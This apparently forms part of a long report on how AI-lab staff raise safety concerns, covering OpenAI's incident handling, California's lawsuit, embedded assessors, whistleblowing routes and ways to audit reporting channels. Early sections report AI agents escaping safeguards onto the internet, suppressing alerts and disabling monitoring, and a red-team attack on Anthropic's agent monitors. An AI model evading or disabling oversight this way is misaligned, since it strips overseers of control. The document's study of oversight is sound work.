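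The 30-minute rule would have pointed towards a pause on 27 June, because the responders had found that the alert was real. But the rule applies only to alerts severe enough to page someone, and scanning inside a research network might not have qualified. OpenAI was still defining severity in August.

A new protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from the developers' intentions, should help with the May failure. It will specify what staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and which teams must join the response. It will also specify who can pause an activity and who can approve restarting it, which was the decision that went wrong on 7 July. The protocol covers what employees notice as well as what automated monitors detect.

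By September the new arrangements had produced mixed results. OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and onto the internet, and that a review had found other instances that nobody had detected at the time. But the company also paused training of its most advanced models and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns raised by its own researchers, according to DT Next. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says the lawsuit noted a further OpenAI report from the following month, that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Because monitoring can fail in this way, a lab still needs staff who notice problems and report them.

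OpenAI has done much less about the kind of failure that the e-mails exposed. The new monitoring gives the two employees roughly what they wanted, but the plan doesn't require an executive to answer the next person who thinks a safeguard is too weak, and it gives that person no way to appeal. The protocol begins only when a model misbehaves, so it wouldn't help an engineer who thinks her lab's biological weapons tests are inadequate. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee have both helped review the remedies, so they could still fix this.

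### Whether California's lawsuit relies on ignored warnings

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient.

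The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two kinds of failure, and the difference could matter in court. Missing a sign suggests carelessness, but ignoring one suggests that leaders understood the danger, which would fit the state's claim that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The May and June signals came in the weeks before the attack, and by OpenAI's account its response leaders missed at least part of what those signals meant. The employees' e-mails, sent months earlier, would probably be better evidence of knowledge, because executives answered them.

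The state may not have those e-mails. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, which wouldn't include messages between its staff. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to contact it. Bonta has since used stronger language than the complaint, writing in a newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

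Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also described the company's work since the incident as extensive and transparent. Other labs' models have also broken into outside systems during tests, which supports his point that the problem is widespread but doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI carried on despite warnings.

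No court has ruled on any of this. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. If the case reaches the stage where the two sides exchange internal documents, those could show when the two employees wrote, exactly what the executives answered, and how many alerts like the one on 27 June had come to nothing.

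## What staff can do when the internal pathway fails

The two OpenAI employees who warned that the company wasn't monitoring its models properly had already written to its top executives, so they had nobody left in management to persuade. The engineer could end up in the same position if her lab's leaders dismiss her concern about its tests for biological weapons risks and keep the release date, but she would still have several options.

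| Route | Who hears her | What they can do | What it could cost her | Effect on the internal pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to the board | Directors | Overrule the chief executive | Her managers' goodwill | Strengthens it |
| Embedded assessor | Outside evaluators working inside the lab | Check her claim, take it to leaders and perhaps publish it | Her job, if the lab thinks she shared too much | Strengthens it if leaders have to respond |
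| Regulator | State, federal or EU officials | Demand documents, sue or seek fines | Legal fees and years of uncertainty | Mostly replaces it |
| Public statement | Anyone | Put pressure on the lab | Her job, and perhaps a lawsuit | Replaces it for that concern |
| Resignation | Colleagues, and the public if she explains herself | Very little directly | Her salary, unvested shares and access | Removes her from it |

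With a release three weeks away, only the board and perhaps the assessors are likely to act in time.

### Appealing to the board

Directors can overrule a chief executive in a day, and they may learn from a staff message something their executives haven't told them. OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 followed its directors' decision to act on such a message.

That autumn, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director himself, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took concerns about Sam Altman to OpenAI's directors. Sutskever later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that he had written a 52-page memo for the three directors who didn't work there. The memo accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a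 way to make the discussion disappear.

At least one of the complaints was about safety procedure. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), Altman had told Murati that the company's lawyers didn't think a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before a safety board that OpenAI ran with Microsoft. OpenAI's top lawyer told her he didn't know where Altman had got that impression.

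On 17 November the board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It gave staff no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire anyone who left, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. He regained his board seat the following March, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

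The board had the right to fire its chief executive, but it couldn't stop the staff from taking their work to Microsoft. If they had gone, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no employees.

Staff had several reasons to side with Altman besides trust in him. The directors gave them nothing to weigh against his record. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal would have been worth little without a functioning company. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said staff had believed OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that some feared retaliation if he came back and they hadn't supported him. So the signatures don't show that 700 people had considered the concerns and rejected them.

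The 2023 crisis at OpenAI is only partly comparable to the engineer's case. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated the crisis for OpenAI, concluded that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. The engineer would be asking for a two-week delay, which would threaten her colleagues' jobs and shares much less and which the directors could explain to staff briefly. But directors who remember the crisis may still hesitate to overrule an executive the company depends on. A formal right of appeal would help by making it a routine part of their job to hear from her.

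Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, wrote to the company's directors and safety committees only after losing their jobs. Among other things, they asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported that OpenAI's research leaders replied in public. The directors may have answered privately, but an appeal to the board has little value if managers answer it instead.

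### Talking to embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whose access inside a lab is similar to an employee's. The engineer could show her test results to an assessor without sending anything dangerous outside the lab. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Altman both promised in September 2026 to host such assessors, but the arrangements that followed differ considerably.

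On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. Employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR doesn't need permission to publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* added that the team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

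These are good terms for someone with a concern because she can simply start talking, though it is less clear whether she can do so in private. METR's team works on Anthropic's laptops, so she would be wise to assume that the company could read her messages. Being allowed to share information also doesn't guarantee that her identity will be kept confidential.

The engineer may also have trouble finding the right expert. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that also reviews Anthropic's models, is probably better placed than METR to judge biological weapons tests. But it is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators and needs the company's approval to publish.

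Redactions can also remove a lot. In November METR published a report on how fast Anthropic's models were improving, from a project separate from the embedded team's. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and had made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but a lab could use it to justify redacting many kinds of finding.

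OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Apollo Research has a team of six there for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower job than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to judge the company's alignment tests, with a longer visit planned for early 2027. Goodfire analyses what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed all this work but argued that it fell well short of Altman's promise. None of the four, for example, is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

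If the engineer worked at OpenAI, her concern about biological weapons tests would apparently fall outside all four assignments. She might not get to raise it with the assessors anyway. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which draws on reporting by NPR, describes a rule requiring assessors to involve management before any substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other people and that the industry has no settled standards yet.

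If an employee tells Apollo something, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm a claim. The rule is sensible because an offhand remark may be wrong, but it works badly for a tester whose main evidence is what she saw and whose employer would rather not confirm it.

The October dismissals may deter OpenAI's staff more than any of these terms. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI says its investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond what the three had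 described. Even if that is true, their former colleagues can't tell from the case what they can safely share with an assessor.

An assessor who agrees with the engineer also needs a way to make the lab respond. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes raising findings through up to three levels.

1. The assessor reports to a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is accountable for the lab's response.
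2. If a concern is especially serious or remains unresolved, it goes to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.
3. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, the assessor sends a largely unredacted report to a government body.

They also want labs to publish their reasons for rejecting an assessor's recommendations. That would give the engineer a written answer, though only when the public got it too. They expect agreement on reporting to governments to be hard to reach while labs host assessors voluntarily, and they leave open what is serious enough to take to the board.

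METR had tried the idea at Anthropic in March 2026, when one person spent three weeks attacking the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues found no sign of a formal escalation procedure in METR's public account, but Anthropic fixed one flaw within 24 hours. That is encouraging, although it is much easier for a company to agree to fix a software bug than to change a launch date.

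### Reporting to a regulator

The California Attorney General receives reports under SB 53 and can sue a lab. The act also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from any member of the public. A contractor can use that route, though the special protection from retaliation would probably not apply. The engineer is reporting a weak test rather than an incident, so the Attorney General is the more natural choice for her.

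The EU's AI Office opened an online tool in November 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can write in any official EU language, remain anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Since August 2026 the office has had the power to investigate and fine the companies behind general-purpose models, so a good report could lead to an investigation or a fine. But the tool is only for breaches of the Act, so an engineer's safety concern might not qualify.

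Neither office appears to have published how many reports it has received. California's first annual count is due from January 2027. That number will need some explanation, because a few people can send many of the reports. The SEC counted almost 25,000 whistleblower tips in its 2024 financial year, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them.

Regulators have powers that assessors lack, but they are slow and often can't tell people who report concerns what is happening with their reports. A tip may do more good when investigators are already at work. That could be true now, because the Federal Trade Commission has opened a broad inquiry into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

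People who report safety concerns can face the consequences for years. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, faced surveillance and sanctions at work, according to AIWI. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but was still unemployed when AIWI published its account.

### Speaking publicly while still employed

Some staff take their concerns to journalists and stay anonymous. AIWI found 16 such cases at AI and large technology companies between March 2025 and February 2026, six of them about OpenAI. Journalists can press a lab to explain why it didn't rerun a biological weapons test, though they can't rerun the test themselves.

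Anonymity is at least as fragile outside a lab as inside it. AIWI's collection includes a report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to employees' Slack messages, email and documents, and used it to work out who had seen the leaked information in news stories. Companies have a legitimate need to find people who leak trade secrets, but the same tool would also identify an engineer who told a reporter about a safety concern.

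AIWI also studied six people who raised concerns under their own names. All six tried internal channels before going outside, and in every case the company changed something. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because AIWI chose which cases to publish after reviewing more than 70, and some of the changes were small. Microsoft, for example, updated the safety features in an image generator but kept it on sale.

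A joint statement carries less risk for each person. In July 2026, staff from several labs signed Pacing the Frontier, which called for governments and industry to have the option of slowing AI development. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang counted 1,386 signatures, including her own, and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, so employees were unlikely to get into trouble for signing. But a statement that so many people can agree on can't include much about one lab's weak tests.

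Korbak spoke up alone, posting on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI fired him about three weeks later and says the firing was unrelated to the post.

### Resigning and explaining why

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

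Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reported that Coxon thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere. His complaint was that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, not that Anthropic had refused to hear him. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic had but were racing anyway because they expected nobody else to behave responsibly.

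Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, wrote in reply that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A lab where a senior researcher can say this in public probably doesn't punish people for worrying. But his colleagues' agreement is little use to Coxon if it doesn't change what the lab does.

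In an essay published four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called on the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to hosting embedded assessors. Coxon may have influenced the essay, though Amodei had already signed Pacing the Frontier and was also responding to months of incidents. There was little sign of a slower pace by early November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

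David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, published an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026 titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He argued that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care, and that frontier labs should run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of backup for inevitable human errors. According to Financial Express, OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

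The answer is fair, since OpenAI has done both, but it doesn't address Robinson's point that a lab in a permanent hurry will make mistakes between the pauses. A concern about culture is also unusually hard to pursue through an internal pathway. The engineer can ask for a test to be rerun, but Robinson would have had to ask executives to change how they run the company.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, has also published recorded testimony from lab staff. As with the essays, the people who volunteer are probably more worried than their colleagues. They may still be right, and outsiders can learn things from them that would not be in any policy document.

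Resigning is a poor way to change one decision. The engineer would lose access to the test results when she left, and confidentiality agreements would limit what she could say about them. Resigning makes more sense for someone like Coxon, who objected to the whole enterprise and no longer wanted to contribute to it.

### Whether an outside route makes managers listen

A manager who knows that a concern could reach an assessor or a newspaper has more reason to deal with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rerunning the engineer's tests would cost the lab $10 million in delay and news of the weak tests would cost it $100 million. A manager who cared only about money would rerun the tests if the chance of exposure were above 10%.

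But the manager could also try to lower the chance of exposure. He could show the results to fewer people, discuss them by phone instead of on Slack, or move the engineer to another project. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves around assessors or move sensitive discussions to places the assessors can't see. The threat of exposure can therefore lead a manager to improve the tests or to hide the results more carefully, depending on which is easier.

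There is decent evidence that exposure works. OpenAI's paperwork had threatened departing employees' equity for years, and the company dropped the threat within days of the first news report. In a 2017 study of American companies, the accounting researcher Jaron Wilde found less financial misreporting at companies that had faced a whistleblower's allegations than at similar companies that hadn't. But accounting has clear rules and outside auditors, so financial misreporting may be harder to hide than a safety problem at a lab.

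The worry that outside routes drain a lab of dissenters is also partly justified. Within about two months, OpenAI and Anthropic lost Coxon, Robinson and the three fired researchers, and nobody can quickly replace Robinson's knowledge of 12 launches. The people left behind may complain less, as Hirschman's theory predicts. But outside routes didn't necessarily cause these departures. Coxon and Robinson left over problems they didn't think their labs would solve, and OpenAI dismissed the other three.

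Whether managers fix a problem or hide it probably depends most on whom staff tell outside the lab. An assessor with standing access to test records makes a problem hard to hide, and an employee who talks to one can keep her job if the lab honours its terms with the assessor. A leak to a journalist gives the lab an excuse to restrict access, so the next tester sees less. A lab that wants to hear about problems early should therefore give assessors generous terms, even though this will sometimes embarrass it.

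### Whether to report inside or outside first

The National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, according to AIWI. OpenAI tells staff to start with ordinary discussion where they can, though its policy also lets them go straight to the authorities. Both have a stake in which route staff choose. Whistleblower lawyers like the center's leader often earn a share of the awards that agencies pay, while a lab would prefer to learn of a problem before prosecutors do.

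The center's advice makes most sense for fraud. Someone who is stealing will destroy the evidence if a colleague warns him, and an agency can still punish the theft a year later. But no agency is likely to rerun the engineer's tests within three weeks, and the people who could do so work at the lab or already have access to it. If she reports outside the lab first, she will probably get an investigation only after the model is on sale.

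The SEC doesn't require employees to report securities violations internally before they can earn an award. But if an employee does report internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her as if she had come to it on the day she reported internally, and using the internal system can increase her award. This is a sensible compromise, and labs and regulators could copy it for safety concerns, with a limit of days instead of months when a release is close.

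Until they do, the engineer should first talk to an independent lawyer, as AIWI recommends, to learn which reports the law protects before she makes one. Then it seems best for her to raise the concern internally, in writing, and to set a date in advance for taking it further. Without a date, the lab can keep considering her concern until it has released the model.

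## Measuring whether a pathway works

OpenAI and Anthropic publish policies describing what should happen after someone raises a safety concern, but neither publishes figures on what happened to earlier concerns. Staff who raise a concern therefore have to rely on the pathway with weak evidence about whether it works.

Evidence is useful only if a working pathway would be much more likely to produce it than a nominal one. A good written policy doesn't meet that standard, because a lab that ignores its staff can publish the same text as a lab that listens to them. A lab's description of its own system isn't much better. In a survey published as *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked companies with an unpublished whistleblowing policy why they kept it private. xAI answered that its policy only applied to xAI employees, which would also be true of many staff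 policies that companies publish.

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence, starting with the weakest.

| Evidence | What it can show | How a lab could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | What the lab has promised | Promise things that nobody will check |
| Number of reports | Whether anyone uses the channel | Count every workplace grievance as a concern |
| Time to close a case | Whether cases sit untouched | Close cases without examining them |
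| Share of reports substantiated | Whether investigators ever agree with staff | Log only the reports that are easy to confirm |
| Staff surveys | Whether people feel safe and expect action | Run the survey just after bonuses, and leave out people who quit |
| Test reports | Whether a report reaches someone who can answer it | Work out which reports are tests |
| Traced decisions | Whether concerns change what the lab does | Let management choose the cases |

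### What the number of reports shows

Fewer reports don't necessarily mean fewer problems, though executives may assume they do. According to NAVEX's *Research*, many leadership teams had a stated goal of receiving no reports, which a company can easily achieve by not telling staff that the system exists. NAVEX sells reporting systems, including the one Anthropic uses, so it has a commercial reason to treat reports as good news, but academic research suggests the same.

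Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared medication errors in eight units at two hospitals. The nursing teams that rated their managers and working relationships most highly had more recorded errors, although Edmondson had expected well-led teams to make fewer. A second researcher, who knew neither the error counts nor the ratings, observed and interviewed the teams. Nurses in the units with many recorded errors tended to talk about mistakes openly, while nurses in some of the other units feared blame and kept quiet. So the counts seemed to depend heavily on how willing people were to report. But eight units is a very small sample, and nobody could count the errors that staff had hidden, so the study can't establish that the well-led teams were safer.

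Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, using data from a provider of reporting systems. Companies with more internal reports went on to have fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the sums involved were smaller.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two researchers' summary of an earlier version, gives the size of the effect. Companies that used the system more by one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%. If the number of reports mainly reflected how many problems a company had, the heavier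 users should have faced more lawsuits.

This doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. Companies with weaker governance used their systems less, so good management may have led to both more reports and fewer lawsuits. The reports also concerned matters like harassment, theft and accounting, where a company that learns of a problem early can usually fix it. A rise in reports at a lab is therefore a mildly good sign, and a fall needs an explanation.

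### Current benchmarks

Two recent surveys give an idea of what is normal. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers its customers worldwide. ASIC (2025), Australia's corporate regulator, sent a questionnaire to Australian companies.

| | NAVEX, 2025 | ASIC, July 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 4,052 | 134 |
| Median reports per 100 employees | 1.65 | 0.22 |
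| Share substantiated | 44% (median) | 24% (average) |
| Time to close a case | 28 days (median) | 49 days (average) |
| Treatment of quiet organisations | Leaves out any with fewer than 10 reports | Includes them; 22% had no reports |

At a company with 5,300 employees, roughly Anthropic's size when it listed its shares, NAVEX's median would mean about 87 reports a year and ASIC's about 12. Much of the difference probably arises because NAVEX's sample includes only companies that have bought a reporting system, and excludes those whose staff hardly use it. A lab that size with 40 reports a year could call itself unusually quiet by NAVEX's median or unusually open by ASIC's.

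Neither benchmark counts disputes over technical risk separately. Nearly half the reports in NAVEX's data were about workplace conduct, such as harassment and discrimination. A lab could match both medians with complaints of that kind without receiving any objections to a test of dangerous capabilities.

The number of reports also depends on how well the system is publicized to staff. Among ASIC's companies with at least 5,000 employees, those that regularly trained staff about the system had a median of 0.45 reports per 100 employees, compared with 0.05 for those that provided no training. So a lab could probably get more reports through training alone.

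Speed and substantiation are just as hard to interpret. ASIC found that companies that took under three weeks on average to close a case substantiated only 15% of cases, while slower companies substantiated between 26% and 33%. Perhaps the fast companies didn't investigate thoroughly, but there were only four of them, so this is weak evidence at most.

NAVEX also found that companies substantiated 16% of retaliation reports. This rate may be low because staff often suspect retaliation where there was none, or because investigators are reluctant to find against a manager. Only someone who reread the files could tell which explanation is right.

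### When a channel receives no reports

Thirty of the companies in ASIC's survey had received no reports in a year, and six of those had more than 2,500 employees. ASIC said there could be innocent explanations, such as managers settling problems early or the business having few risks. It also told companies with few or no reports to ask whether staff knew about the channel and trusted it, and whether anyone was recording any reports that staff made.

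Anthropic gave an answer of this kind in 2025, when METR was reviewing its pilot report on sabotage risk and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or anything it relied on. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance related to sabotage risks or mitigations.

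The value of such an answer depends on how often a trusted channel would also receive no reports. Suppose staff trust the channel at 100 labs and distrust it at another 100. Suppose also that problems are common enough that only 5% of trusted channels go a year without a report, compared with 60% of distrusted ones (all these numbers are invented). Five trusted channels and 60 distrusted ones would then receive no reports that year. If all we know about a lab is that its channel received none, the chance that staff trust it is 5 in 65, or about 8%.

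Now suppose problems are rare, so a trusted channel is silent 50% of the time and a distrusted one 90% of the time. The chance that a silent channel is trusted rises to 50 in 140, or about 36%.

Both figures are below the 50% we started with. As long as people are less likely to use a channel they distrust, silence isn't evidence of trust. It can be evidence that a lab has few problems, but only if we already have other reasons to think staff would have spoken up. A single report would raise the chance that staff trust the channel to about 70% if problems are common (95 in 135) and 83% if they are rare (50 in 60).

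The numbers for rare problems probably fit Anthropic's answer better, because it covered a narrow kind of breach. Staff who disagreed with the sabotage report also had an easier outlet, since the company had asked an internal team to criticise it. So we can learn very little from the answer about whether Anthropic's staff trust the channel. METR would have learned more from a count of all the safety concerns staff had raised about the model, including those that involved no breach of the RSP.

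METR did try to check other things Anthropic told it. It asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions about the model and its training, then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic called for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had done only one interview when it published its review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one person can't confirm much, and the interview was meant to check those assumptions rather than the answer about whistleblowing.

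Asking for details was more productive. Anthropic first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A company's first answer can be wrong even if it is honest, so an assessor who is told there were no staff reports should ask where the company looked and how many staff could name the reporting channel.

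METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents involving its models, so that a claim to have found nothing concerning would be more convincing. The same reasoning applies to staff concerns, since a lab that records only formal reports can't know how many informal ones it has missed.

### Two questions to ask staff

England's National Health Service (NHS) asks its staff whether they feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns them, and whether they are confident that the organisation would address their concern if they did. A lab could copy both questions almost word for word.

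In autumn 2025, 60.29% said they felt safe and 47.59% were confident of action, according to the NHS Staff Survey (2026). The results cover about 751,000 people at 206 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. The gap of 12.7 percentage points means that at least one person in eight feels safe speaking up but isn't confident that it would lead to anything. (The true share is higher if some people expect action but don't feel safe.)

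A nominal pathway where nobody punishes staff but nothing changes ought to produce a wide gap between the share of staff who feel safe raising concerns and the share who expect action. A lab that asks only whether staff feel safe would miss this. A narrow gap isn't always good, though. If 20% of a lab's staff feel safe and 15% expect action, the gap is much narrower than the NHS's, but the lab has a far worse problem.

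The NHS also asks staff specifically about unsafe clinical practice, which is closer to the engineer's worry about weak tests. More people would feel secure raising that (71.10%), but only 55.49% were confident that their organisation would act, a gap of 15.6 points. All four percentages were at their lowest in five years. The gaps have barely changed since 2021, so staff confidence in speaking up and in the response has fallen at about the same rate.

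Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, pointed out that more than 280,000 respondents to the survey could not say they felt safe, but that group includes people who gave a neutral answer as well as people who feel unsafe. About half of those invited didn't respond, and they may differ from those who did. The share who felt safe was 69.80% at community trusts but 54.47% at ambulance trusts, a difference that an overall average doesn't show. A lab's product and biosecurity teams could differ just as much. But a lab can't publish results for a team of six without exposing individuals, so an outside organisation should hold the detailed answers.

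A lab could send the survey to anyone who quit in the past year, to hear from people who gave up and left. The lab could also ask everyone whether they had a safety concern they didn't raise, and if so, why not. The answers would give a rough count of the concerns that never enter the pathway, which a study of past reports can't provide.

AIWI is asking similar questions from outside the labs, through an anonymous survey it designed with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers what stops people from speaking up, which channels they know about and how companies evaluate concerns. AIWI has promised a report but doesn't appear to have published one yet.

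The report will probably be more useful for understanding the industry than for judging any one lab, because respondents don't have to name their employer and AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies. AIWI can't demand proof of employment without giving up respondents' anonymity, so it relies partly on questions that only insiders should be able to answer.

### Sending test reports

For *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) sent made-up reports to the hotlines of nearly 250 large American companies. The four scenarios involved manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. In each message, he described a possible problem and asked what to do about it. About two weeks later, he checked whether the company had answered.

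A fifth of the companies had a fault that hindered reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, an email address that bounced or a link to the wrong website. About 10% did not respond in time. No policy document would have revealed these problems, and the companies may not have known about them.

*The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), the working version of the study, describes the replies. One company answered the bribery question after three weeks and explained that something had happened with the mailbox. Some companies that showed signs of weak internal controls replied, without asking for more information, that the possible bribe could go ahead. But more than 90% of companies responded in reasonable time, and Soltes concluded that critics had overstated how often companies ignore reports.

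Soltes mostly tested whether a report arrives and gets an answer, but he stressed that a company can have a good hotline and still investigate badly. He quoted an audit manager at ADT, a home security company whose ethics hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. The manager said nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. More than seven calls over two years had pointed to the same theft scheme, which cost the company over $100,000. If someone had acted on the first call, the loss might have been only $7,000.

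Soltes could do little to test how companies investigate reports. His university's lawyers worried that a false report could count as fraudulent misrepresentation, so he asked about hypothetical situations, which gave the companies nothing further to investigate. A lab that agrees to be tested can let an assessor test its investigations much more fully.

### How to audit a pathway

The strongest evidence comes from following real concerns through to the decisions they were meant to influence. An embedded assessor with broad access or an internal audit team that reports to the board could do this. The audit would have five steps, and a lab could game each of them.

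1. *Sample past concerns.* The auditor collects concerns from formal reports, launch meetings, Slack threads and emails to executives, then picks about 40 at random. The Compliance team's log isn't enough. It might well have contained no trace of the emails in which two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. Management could game this step by handing over a tidy list, so the auditor needs to search the original records.
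2. *Trace each concern to a decision.* For each one, the auditor establishes who received it, who examined it, who decided and when. Managers could write up a convincing history afterwards, so only documents that predate the decision should count.
3. *Compare what happened with the earlier plan.* The auditor finds the last version of the plan from before anyone raised the concern, and checks whether the release date, tests or safeguards changed. A manager could set an unrealistically early date so that an ordinary delay looks like a concession. It therefore helps to look at similar launches that drew no concerns. If 40% of those slipped by two weeks anyway, a two-week delay after a concern proves much less.
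4. *Interview the people who raised concerns a year later.* By then they will have had a performance review and probably a bonus. The auditor can ask whether they got an answer to their evidence and whether they would speak up again, and can compare their pay and promotions with those of similar colleagues. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff surveys found perceived reprisals that its written policy would never have revealed. A lab could steer the auditor towards contented employees, so the auditor should choose whom to interview, include people who have left, and get the lab to release them in writing from any duty to stay silent.
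5. *Submit test concerns.* The lab tells staff at the start of the year that some concerns will be tests, but not when they will come or what they will be about. The assessor might write up a biological weapons test with a serious hidden flaw, and another that looks suspicious but is sound. An examiner who recognises a test could give it special care, so ordinary employees should submit them on the assessor's behalf.

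The auditor also needs to know which of the 40 real concerns were sound. Experts from outside the lab could judge this from the evidence available at the time. They shouldn't know what the lab decided or how things turned out, because either could bias them.

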